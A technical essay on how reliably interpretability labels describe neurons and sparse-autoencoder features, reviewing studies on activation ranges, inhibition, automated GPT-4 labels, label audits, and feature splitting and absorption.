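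Ablating the neuron by setting it to zero probably makes its effect look more spread out than it is. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 on 49,000 ordinary pictures and 5 on the other 1,000, and that its effect is proportional to how much the ablation changes its activation. Setting it to zero changes it on every picture, and the 1,000 strong ones account for only 17% of the effect. Setting it to its average of 0.59 instead hardly changes it on ordinary pictures, so the strong ones account for 50%. An auditor who wants to know what a neuron contributes beyond its usual level might prefer the second figure. Either way, 15 of those 1,000 pictures would account for less than 1% of the effect, so the case against labeling a neuron from its top 15 still holds.

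### A neuron as a weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng also examined what triggers weaker responses. They divided a neuron's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into eight equal intervals and identified the categories of picture in each one. Neuron 136, in the last group of layers, responds to snow and skiing at the top of its range and to dogs and similar animals lower down. Labels based on its top pictures mention only the snow. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its range, though the kinds of bird change with the activation.

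An auditor could write a separate label for each range, as researchers have also done for text models. Oikarinen and Weng object that one such method, with five ranges, ends up with 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways. They prefer a single weighted sum, which predicts the neuron's activation on a picture $x$ as

$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j \, P(c_j \mid x)$$

where $P(c_j \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_j$ is present and $w_j$ is its weight. The formula for neuron 136 begins

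$$2.78 \times \text{snowmobile} + 2.60 \times \text{ski} + 1.97 \times \text{sled} + \dots$$

so a picture that certainly contains skis, but no snowmobile or sled, gets 2.60 from these three terms.

Another neuron in the same layers has the full description

$$5.43 \times \text{fluorescent} + 4.86 \times \text{diving} + 4.35 \times \text{aquarium} + 4.00 \times \text{darkness} + 3.36 \times \text{digital clock} + 0.40$$

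An image of a digital clock in the dark, with nothing else from the list in it, should therefore activate the neuron at 7.76. Together, the terms suggest that the neuron responds to things that glow in the dark, which neither "aquarium" nor "digital clock" would convey alone.

To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng estimate how likely each concept is to appear in each picture, using either human labels or SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. A program then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would barely improve the prediction. For neurons in the last layers of ResNet-50, the program used between four and five concepts on average.

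On pictures the program had not used, the predictions based on SigLIP had an average correlation of 0.38 with the neurons' real activations, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for three older methods. Some of this lead comes from testing the descriptions with a model closely related to the one that helped write them. With a less closely related model, the average correlation was 0.30, still higher than for the older methods.

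This is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activation. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, the resulting error was only about 7% smaller than when they fixed the neuron at its average. They suspect that many neurons have no short description. They also hope that descriptions of the whole range of activations will be harder to manipulate, since whoever trains a model can alter what a unit's top pictures show.

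In a side experiment, they tried the method on a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In the last block, the average correlation was 0.35 for MLP neurons but only 0.15 for single coordinates of the residual stream. One block earlier, the gap was much smaller, at 0.31 against 0.26. This somewhat supports the view that BERT's hidden-state coordinates were a poor stand-in for MLP neurons.

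### Pictures that suppress a unit

Top pictures also leave out what inhibits a unit. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a banana unit that must not fire on a duck's bill. If the bill shares some of a banana's shape and color, other parts of the network have to reduce the unit's activation. The unit's top pictures don't show this inhibition because they are all bananas.

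Looking at the pictures with the lowest activations is a natural but flawed remedy. In a network that uses ReLU, strongly and slightly suppressed units both end up at zero, so the difference between them has no effect on later layers. Training is therefore very unlikely to have shaped the negative weights to produce that difference.

People also find it hard to recognize the pictures that suppress a unit. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 people six pictures that excited a direction in InceptionV1, then asked them which of nine new pictures would excite it most and which would suppress it most. Participants were good at picking the exciting picture in all three layers tested, but they were significantly better at picking the suppressing picture in the first layer than in the two later ones. In the first layer, suppressing pictures look roughly like the exciting ones with their colors reversed,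 but by the late layers the two sets seem unrelated.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore suggest looking at pictures that excite and suppress a unit at the same time. They calculate an attribution score for everything in an earlier layer that feeds into the unit, then add up the positive and negative scores separately. If both totals are large and the unit stays near zero, the picture contains something that would have activated the unit if something else hadn't canceled it. For a curve-detecting unit, one such picture has a curve at the preferred angle in one place and a curve at the opposite angle in another.

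An auditor therefore can't tell from a silent unit alone whether the concept is absent or is present along with something that suppresses the unit. The method doesn't fully distinguish the two cases, because superposition can produce the same pattern. If concepts overlap in the earlier layer, an irrelevant one can raise the unit's activation through some connections and lower it through others. Hamblin and colleagues found that in deeper layers the same pictures appeared for many different units, as one would expect if interference were the cause.

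### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

In vision transformers, auditors often go beyond the top pictures and look at which patch of a picture activates an SAE feature most. Attention moves information between patches, so the feature may be responding to something elsewhere in the picture, even though it is natural to assume that it responds to the contents of that patch.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for features whose most active image patch differs from what triggers them. They studied CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor in the background of a picture. Attribution traced the activation to spilled pills, and the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. An auditor who looked only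 at the most active patch would have missed both.

To test the attributions, Han and colleagues started with a blank picture and added patches of the original one by one. The feature's activation recovered faster when they started with the patches with the highest attribution scores than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. This is good evidence that attribution finds the relevant patches more reliably than activation does, although a mostly blank picture is unlike the model's usual inputs.

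Cases like "Despair" are a minority. Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match the patches that caused the activation. They flagged few in the early layers, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Many of the flagged features represented abstract or composite concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour". The researchers concede that these judgments are subjective, but they suggest that the most active patch is usually a fair guide and fails mainly for abstract concepts, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most.

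### Which evidence predicts a feature best

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these options, with a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of the human participants. The language model received evidence about an SAE feature and had to pick which of two new pictures activated the feature more. The features came from two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. For each vision model, the experiment used one general collection of pictures (ImageNet) and three specialized ones (two of birds, NABirds and CUB, and one of cars), with 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs of pictures in each case.

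They tried four kinds of evidence. The first was top pictures with a colored overlay marking where the feature was active. The second was one-sentence text labels that the same language model wrote after seeing the top pictures. The third was bottom pictures, which had low activations. The fourth, which they call intervention reconstructions, shows what the feature does to a picture. They turn the feature up or down inside the vision model, and a separate decoder converts the altered activations back into an image.

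The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each collection and vision model. Chance is 50%.

| Collection and model | Text label | Top pictures | Top + reconstructions | Top + bottom | All three kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
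| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| Average | 63.6 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 71.7 | 72.7 |

Top pictures beat text labels in all eight comparisons, by 3.2 points on average. Adding bottom pictures gave the largest gain, about 5 points, because they show what the feature ignores and so rule out some of the labels that would fit the top pictures. Most of them aren't suppressing pictures in Hamblin and colleagues' sense, because an SAE feature can't go below zero.

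The reconstructions raised accuracy by about one point on average but slightly lowered it on ImageNet with DINOv3. They can still be informative for a particular feature. For one bird feature, the top and bottom pictures didn't make clear whether it responded to the tail's color, its pose or simply a bird in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail feathers whiter, which suggested it was color. However, the technique is not very reliable yet. When Gu and colleagues ran the edited pictures back through the vision model, a single patch feature's activation moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

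The accuracies are much lower than the 92% in the first human study, but the task was harder. Gu and colleagues chose pairs of pictures that the vision model treats as very similar overall but that differ sharply on the feature in question. A pair might show two birds of similar species. This task is closer to an auditor's problem than telling an extreme picture from an irrelevant one. Even with every kind of evidence, the language model was wrong more than a quarter of the time on average.

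A smaller test on 200 bird features suggests that much of the loss occurs when someone summarizes the evidence in a sentence. When the language model had only top pictures, a text label written from them did almost as well as the pictures themselves, at 62.9% against 63.4%. With bottom pictures and reconstructions added, the pictures reached 72.9%, but a label written from them reached only 67.1%.

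## GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons

The largest of the image experiments covered 767 units. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons, or 307,200 in total, which would be hard to label by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label every neuron, then grade the labels by predicting from each one how its neuron would behave. The main objection to the BERT study was that single coordinates of a hidden state shouldn't be expected to mean much, which doesn't apply here because these are MLP neurons.

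### How GPT-4 wrote and scored a label

The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts that contained its highest activations. GPT-4 received these as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short label. These details come from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, gives different figures, with GPT-4 reading the top 20 of 50,000 excerpts. By either account, GPT-4 wrote each label from at most 0.04% of the text, all of it selected for the neuron's highest activations.

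To score the label, GPT-4 played a second role, as a simulator. It received the label and some new excerpts, without the activations, and guessed the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

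where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are averages. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they are no help at all.

Five of the new excerpts contained very high activations, like the excerpts GPT-4 had used for labeling, and the other five came from the corpus at random.

Correlation doesn't show whether a wrong guess about a neuron's activation would affect the model's output, so Bills and colleagues also tried a causal version of the score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed, compared with the change from fixing the neuron at its average. This took a lot of compute, and correlation tracked the causal score reasonably well, so they mostly used correlation.

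OpenAI acknowledges in its shorter announcement of the paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that the "vast majority" of the labels score poorly. The average score was about 0.15. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI adds that most of these neurons are not very interesting.

### Scores on random text

Atkinson and Feucht report that scores were quite low when the simulator was tested on random text alone, and even lower in deeper layers. Adding the top excerpts gave more encouraging results. They mention two reasons for adding these excerpts. Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any firings to predict. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so there may be no short label that covers everything they do. Testing on both kinds of text at least shows how well the method would work if neurons weren't polysemantic.

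Both reasons are sensible, but the choice of excerpts greatly affects the score. The made-up unit from earlier fires at about 9 on 100 weapon requests and at about 4 on 10,000 pieces of chemistry homework, in a corpus of 10 million tokens. If the label is "weapon requests" and the simulator applies it perfectly, the mixed test gives a score of almost exactly 1 whenever the five random excerpts contain no firing, which happens about 72% of the time. If one homework token appears, the score falls only to about 0.99, because one activation of 4 has little effect alongside five activations above 10. Over the whole corpus, the same label has a correlation of 0.21.

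The score of 0.99 is a fair measure only of whether the label separates the neuron's strongest activations from ordinary text. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this reading, since it describes labels scoring above 0.8 as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". An auditor would be misled by reading 0.99 as a score for the label as a whole.

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that would be easier to label than neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction's weights to raise the score, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718 on the mixed test, against 0.147 for neurons. The layer might contain cleaner units than its neurons. However, the search optimized the score itself, so some of the gain could come from whatever the score fails to measure.

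### An audit of 300 high-scoring labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the highest-scoring labels. It drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700, or 0.6% of the total, whose labels scored at least 0.8.

For each label, they built two sets of sentences. For the first, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. If the label is right, the neuron should fire on all of them. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the invalid and ambiguous ones.

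The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels, which is their sensitivity. The labels fit 50% of the text on which the neurons fired, which is their coverage. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall.) The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.50}{0.64 + 0.50} \approx 0.56$$

Randomly paired neurons and labels had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contain information, but the neurons are still poor detectors of the concepts in their labels. On these test sets, an auditor who used one of these neurons to find its labeled concept would miss about a third of the cases, and about half of the cases it flagged would be false positives.

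Some of the individual failures are hard to anticipate from the labels:

| GPT-4's label | Fires in a sentence with | Doesn't fire on | Also fires in a sentence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | revamping a website |
| Color-related words | violet and pink | magenta | opening a bakery |
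| Reflexive pronouns | themselves | herself | twisting a doorknob |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | a software engineer |

The "days of the week" neuron is probably the clearest case of a misleading label, because a reader couldn't tell from either the label or the top examples that Thursday is an exception.

GPT-4's own score did not help identify the bad labels among the 300, where its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within so narrow a range tend to be weak. The score may still be useful across all 307,200 neurons, since a label scoring 0.8 may well be better than one scoring 0.1. But an auditor would naturally start with the highest-scoring labels, and could not use the score to tell which of those to trust.

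The test was strict in some ways. Any activation above zero counted as a firing, so a neuron that responded strongly to its concept and very faintly to other things would have low coverage. A user who cared only about strong firings could reasonably use a higher threshold. The sensitivity test also gave every phrase on GPT-3.5's list equal weight, regardless of how common it is in real text. A neuron that fired on all the common color words but missed a few rare ones like "magenta" would do worse on the list than in practice, though rarity doesn't explain missing a common word like "Thursday".

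Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict a label's concept from one or more neurons. F1 was 0.60 with the one neuron that had the label and 0.29 with a random neuron. With the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from a layer reached 0.69, so choosing 16 neurons by their labels helped very little.

### Why five random excerpts miss most errors

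A label can score close to 1 and still fail half the time because the scoring excerpts are so few and so unevenly chosen. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about half of what it covers. The five top excerpts were chosen because the neuron fires in them, so they won't expose the error unless one also happens to contain "2001". Otherwise, only the five random excerpts could expose it.

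Suppose a fraction $n$ of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001". A random excerpt lacks it with probability $1-n$, and all five lack it with probability $(1-n)^5$, so the chance of catching the error is

$$1 - (1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

When $n$ is 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. The same formula, with the 5 replaced, gives the chance for larger samples:

| Share of excerpts with a counterexample | 5 random excerpts | 100 | 1,000 |
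|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An auditor would need 693 random excerpts for an even chance of seeing one counterexample that occurs in 0.1% of them.

Even these figures overstate how often a wrong label would fail, because a label can pass when the random excerpts include a counterexample. Suppose the neuron fires at full strength on one token in each top excerpt, and one of the random excerpts contains "2001". The simulator then predicts six firings among the 640 tokens, and five of them are real. The correlation is 0.91, well above the threshold of 0.8. It falls to 0.84 if two random excerpts contain "2001", and to 0.79 if three do. When $n$ is 0.1%, the chance that at least three of the five random excerpts contain a counterexample is about one in 100 million.

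Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in their own test by starting from the label instead of the corpus. If half the test phrases are "2001", the error is obvious. The test only works if whoever writes the phrases thinks of the right ones, which is easy for days of the week and much harder for a label like "deceptive intent".

### Whether the labeled neurons affect the output

A neuron may fire on a concept even if the model does not use that neuron when it works with the concept. To test for this, Huang and colleagues chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that together covered about 80,000 of the labels. For each concept, they wrote tasks that depended on it and that the model could do perfectly, such as completing "The capital of Canada is".

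They then ran the model on one prompt while giving some of its neurons the activations they had on another. If the neurons carry the location, then swapping in their values from a prompt about France should make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Ottawa". Huang and colleagues counted how often the answer changed as predicted, and compared three ways of choosing which neurons to swap:

- the neurons whose labels mentioned the concept and had the highest scores
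- the same number of random neurons
- the neurons whose activations best separated the concept's tokens from other tokens in the test prompts

Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better only on numbers, and even there they did far worse than neurons chosen by activation. The comparison favors choosing by activation, because that method had access to the test prompts. But influential neurons did exist, and the labels didn't identify them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

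Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This is weaker evidence against the labels than it sounds, because a neuron can contribute to representing a concept without representing all of it. OpenAI had also said that its method describes a neuron only in terms of the input text. Its example was a neuron that fires on periods, which might cause the model to capitalize the next word or might count sentences. The label "periods" would be correct in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

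### Labels as hypotheses, and later labelers

OpenAI acknowledged that the labels were imperfect when it released them. It warned in the announcement that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. It also reported that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the neuron's activations on them. The long-term aim was to have models form and test hypotheses as a researcher would. Huang and colleagues accept that the labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses, but object to basing decisions on them.

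This is a good defense of publishing the labels, but it leaves users to test them. An auditor who finds a neuron labeled "threats" can treat the label as a hypothesis and test the neuron on threats. But if the auditor searches the 307,200 labels for "threats", finds nothing and moves on, they have relied on all the labels being right.

Lee and colleagues thought the list of alternating tokens and numbers was hard to read, so they later tried showing the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, the average score rose from 0.10 to 0.12 for random neurons and from 0.24 to 0.29 for neurons that already had fairly good labels. With GPT-4 there was no significant difference, though the new prompt was less than half as long.

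The research lab Transluce achieved a much larger improvement. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labeled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate labels for positive and negative activations. They generated 25 candidate labels for each, scored them with a simulator, and kept the best. In one of their examples, five candidates for the same neuron scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best was a list of word fragments containing "ab", while one of the others was mentions of stability or reliability. An auditor who generated only one candidate would probably have had a label that described even the top excerpts badly.

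On 100 random neurons, the automatic labels had an average score of 0.61. A human expert, who saw the same excerpts and could revise each label to improve its score, averaged 0.55. Bills and colleagues got only 0.15 for GPT-2, but much of the difference comes from the simulator used for scoring, which Choi and colleagues had trained on labels much like the ones it scored. With an ordinary prompted model as the simulator, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert. The two studies also used different models and text. The comparison with the expert is more informative, and the automatic labels scored higher with both simulators.

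The scoring excerpts were more lopsided than before, with 20 from the top and still only five chosen at random. The chance of catching a counterexample that appears in 0.1% of the corpus therefore remains 0.5%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't represent a neuron's behavior across its whole range, and that some of the neurons that mattered most to a model's answer had activations below the range the labels describe. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

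Automatic labels now describe a neuron's strongest firings about as well as a careful person working from the same excerpts. But these scores don't show whether sensitivity or coverage has improved since the audit, because nobody in these studies repeated Huang and colleagues' test on the new labels.

### Labeling from the top excerpts in 2026

Researchers have since built labelers that sample weaker firings, write labels in several parts or run their own experiments. *NeuronScope* (2026) has several AI agents revise a label repeatedly and reports higher correlation scores than single-pass methods on three models. But the older method remains common. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a prominent way to label SAE features.

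Neuronpedia, a public website where people look up neurons and features, still offers the 2023 prompts with newer models. For one neuron in the smallest version of GPT-2, it shows two labels written with these prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's label is about names of people and places, while GPT-5's is about a particular basketball player, together with repeated numerals and patterns resembling pictures made of text. Neither label has a score. The newer one may be closer to the truth because it is more specific and mentions two unrelated things, but a visitor can't tell from the labels alone. A simpler method on the site, *np_max-act*, shows the labeling model only the 24 tokens around each of the highest activations.

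These labels also end up in newer tools. Meng and colleagues trained a language model to label a feature from its direction alone, without examples. They trained it on labels from Neuronpedia, but found that these varied substantially in reliability, so they kept only the ones that another model judged coherent, specific and well supported by the top examples. The best version agreed with other Neuronpedia labels on 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct. A mistake common in labels from top examples could pass through both the training and the test.

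### Overly broad labels

Top examples are especially likely to hide that a label is too broad. Leo Gao, a member of the 2023 team, noticed this problem during the project in a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score for this neuron because it fits every top excerpt, and five random excerpts will rarely contain any other use of the word.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to the BERT illusion. In their view, the 2023 score depends disproportionately on recall (their term for coverage), so a label can score well even if the neuron doesn't respond to most of what the label describes. They warn that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow. A larger dictionary has more specific features, so a label of ordinary generality is more likely to be too broad, and the counterexamples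 that would expose it are rarer in the corpus.

Meng and colleagues' examples seem to support this. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the feature consistently activated most strongly on the word "forever". Another feature, labeled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", consistently activated most strongly on "lively", including in descriptions of debates.

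Loose wording also makes broad labels harder to test. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-2 labels. They also discuss the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could include or exclude question marks, so nobody can count a question mark as an error. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better for labels than English.

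Gao and colleagues tried a similar approach, partly because testing English labels for sensitivity with GPT-4 was extremely expensive. Their labels are short patterns of tokens, which can include wildcards. A program takes text on which the feature fires, finds the shortest ending that still makes it fire, and checks which tokens can be replaced without stopping it from firing. The program uses up to 16 firings chosen at random, rather than the strongest ones, and another 16 to measure coverage. Because a program can apply the pattern to any amount of text, measuring sensitivity also takes little compute. One feature's pattern had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05.

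Patterns like these can't express most of the concepts an auditor cares about, but they make a failed label visible. In contrast, the label "stop" looks correct until someone tests it on a sentence about a bus stop.

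## Sparse autoencoder features: clean top examples, missed cases and random networks

Many researchers moved from neurons to SAE features because a feature's top examples usually share one obvious theme. Those examples are a fairly good guide to the inputs that activate the feature strongly, but they don't show which inputs on that theme the feature misses, or whether the feature reflects anything the network learned.

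### How an SAE picks its active features

An SAE's encoder scores every feature in the dictionary and sets most of the scores to zero, giving the feature activations $f_i$. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and sums the results to get $\hat{h}$, a reconstruction of the original activation $h$.

Training adjusts the weights in both parts so that the reconstruction is accurate but only a few features are active. Bricken and colleagues minimized the average of

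$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of activation. A feature tends to stay on only where it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the penalty it adds.

Gao and colleagues, among others, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ highest scores on each token. This is a winner-take-all summary with $k$ winners, and the SAE applies it before an auditor sees the activations. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the four highest scores on some token are 9, 6, 5 and 4.9. The fourth feature gets an activation of zero, as if its concept were absent. On another token, the same feature could score 4.9, rank second and fire. So whether a feature fires depends partly on what else is in the text, and a zero may mean only that its score fell just below the cutoff.

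Bricken and colleagues' main SAE had 4,096 features for the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. Its reconstructions preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, as measured by the loss, so an auditor who read every active feature would still miss about a fifth of that contribution. Their largest SAE, with 131,072 features, preserved up to 94.5%.

### Strong firings fit the label better than weak ones

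Bricken and colleagues examined how well features match their labels across the whole range of activations. Their most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script, whose characters a program can recognize. Arabic accounts for 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The share of Arabic tokens rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

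The label "Arabic script" is therefore right for strong firings and wrong for most of the weakest ones. Bricken and colleagues argue that these errors matter less than they seem, because strong firings change the model's predictions more. The argument is good for a one-layer model, because a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation and most of this feature's total activation came from Arabic text. They concede they have no conclusive argument for deeper models.

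The feature was also far better than any of the layer's neurons. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples contained Arabic.

To see whether this held more widely, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation, not just from the top. On a scale where a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Features fitted their labels better when they fired strongly than when they fired weakly. One possible reason is that the SAE learned a direction at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would still respond most strongly to the right concept but would also respond weakly to other things.

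*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a frontier model. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites it among several studies that found that features matched concepts poorly when checked against independent tests for those concepts.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

The Arabic feature also missed some Arabic. In one sample it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. This is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a concept among several features. Bricken and colleagues' 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to strings that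 encode ordinary text. The 16,384-feature dictionary had many more.

Splitting need not cause much trouble if the auditor finds all the parts. Chanin and colleagues describe a less visible problem, feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it should because a more specific feature activates instead.

Suppose a layer stores "starts with S" and "the word 'short'" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. On the token "short", both concepts are present at strength 1. A clean dictionary would have a feature for each concept, and both would fire. But the SAE can reconstruct the activation equally well with a single feature halfway between the two directions, at an activation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$.

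| | Clean dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on "sun" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Fires on "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" only |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Places used out of $k$ | 2 | 1 |

Both methods reward absorption, which reduces the sparsity penalty on this token by about 30% or frees one of the $k$ places for something else. It doesn't reduce accuracy, because the word "short" always starts with S. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that, for a pair of features, both methods favor this kind of merging over the clean solution whenever the two solutions reconstruct the activation equally well.

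Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a simulation with four made-up concepts and a four-feature SAE. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. But when a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general concept's feature stopped firing wherever the specific concept was present, and the specific concept's feature came to represent both.

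They then looked for the same thing in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for the model Gemma 2 2B. The task was to name a word's first letter, which always has a clear right answer. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the layer's whole activation, and found the SAE feature closest to it in direction. No SAE's features did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active features per token, the first-letter features seldom fired on words that began with another letter, but they missed many words that began with the right one. They missed fewer in SAEs with many active features per token, but fired on the wrong words more often.

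Feature 6510 in one of these SAEs looks like a good "starts with S" detector, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. It is about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe as feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

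Ablation showed that the model uses this contribution. Switching off feature 1085 on "short" affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. When the researchers first removed the part of feature 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, switching off what remained had no significant effect.

An auditor could not learn any of this from top examples. The top examples for feature 6510 would all start with S, and those for feature 1085 would all be "short". The label "short" would be correct for feature 1085, but it leaves out first letters.

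To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words on which none of a letter's main features fired but the probe was right. They counted a case only if a single other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the main feature fires weakly. It also covers only the first 18 of Gemma's 26 layers, because in later layers attention has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

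First letters are an unusually clear-cut concept, and absorption may be more or less common for the concepts auditors care about. But training favors absorption wherever one concept implies another, which is true of most useful categories. Jin and colleagues propose adding a training penalty on pairs of features with similar directions. They calculate it over a batch of tokens instead of one token at a time, so that spreading one concept over several features raises the penalty. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Their theoretical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked, so features would probably still miss some cases.

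### How often features miss similar text

Chanin and colleagues could measure missed cases only because they already had a list of words starting with each letter. For most features, nobody has such a list. Tian and colleagues had a language model write the test cases.

For each feature, the researchers searched 2 million tokens of text and took 15 short passages on which it fired. Ten were top examples, and they drew the other five at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. They gave GPT-4.1-mini these passages, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write ten new ones with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages on which it fires.

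They deliberately left labels out of the prompt. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too broad. Leaving them out also makes a failure more likely to reflect a problem with the feature than with the label.

Their main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Most of the features they evaluated had high sensitivity. Of all the features they evaluated, whether sensitive or not, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9, so an auditor would normally trust them. Among the 1,347:

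- 82 features, or 6%, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less
- 23 features, or 1.7%, had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less
- 8 features didn't fire on any of the new passages

Among 50 well-labeled features like these, an auditor should expect about three to miss at least half of the similar text. The label scores would do little to identify them, since the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

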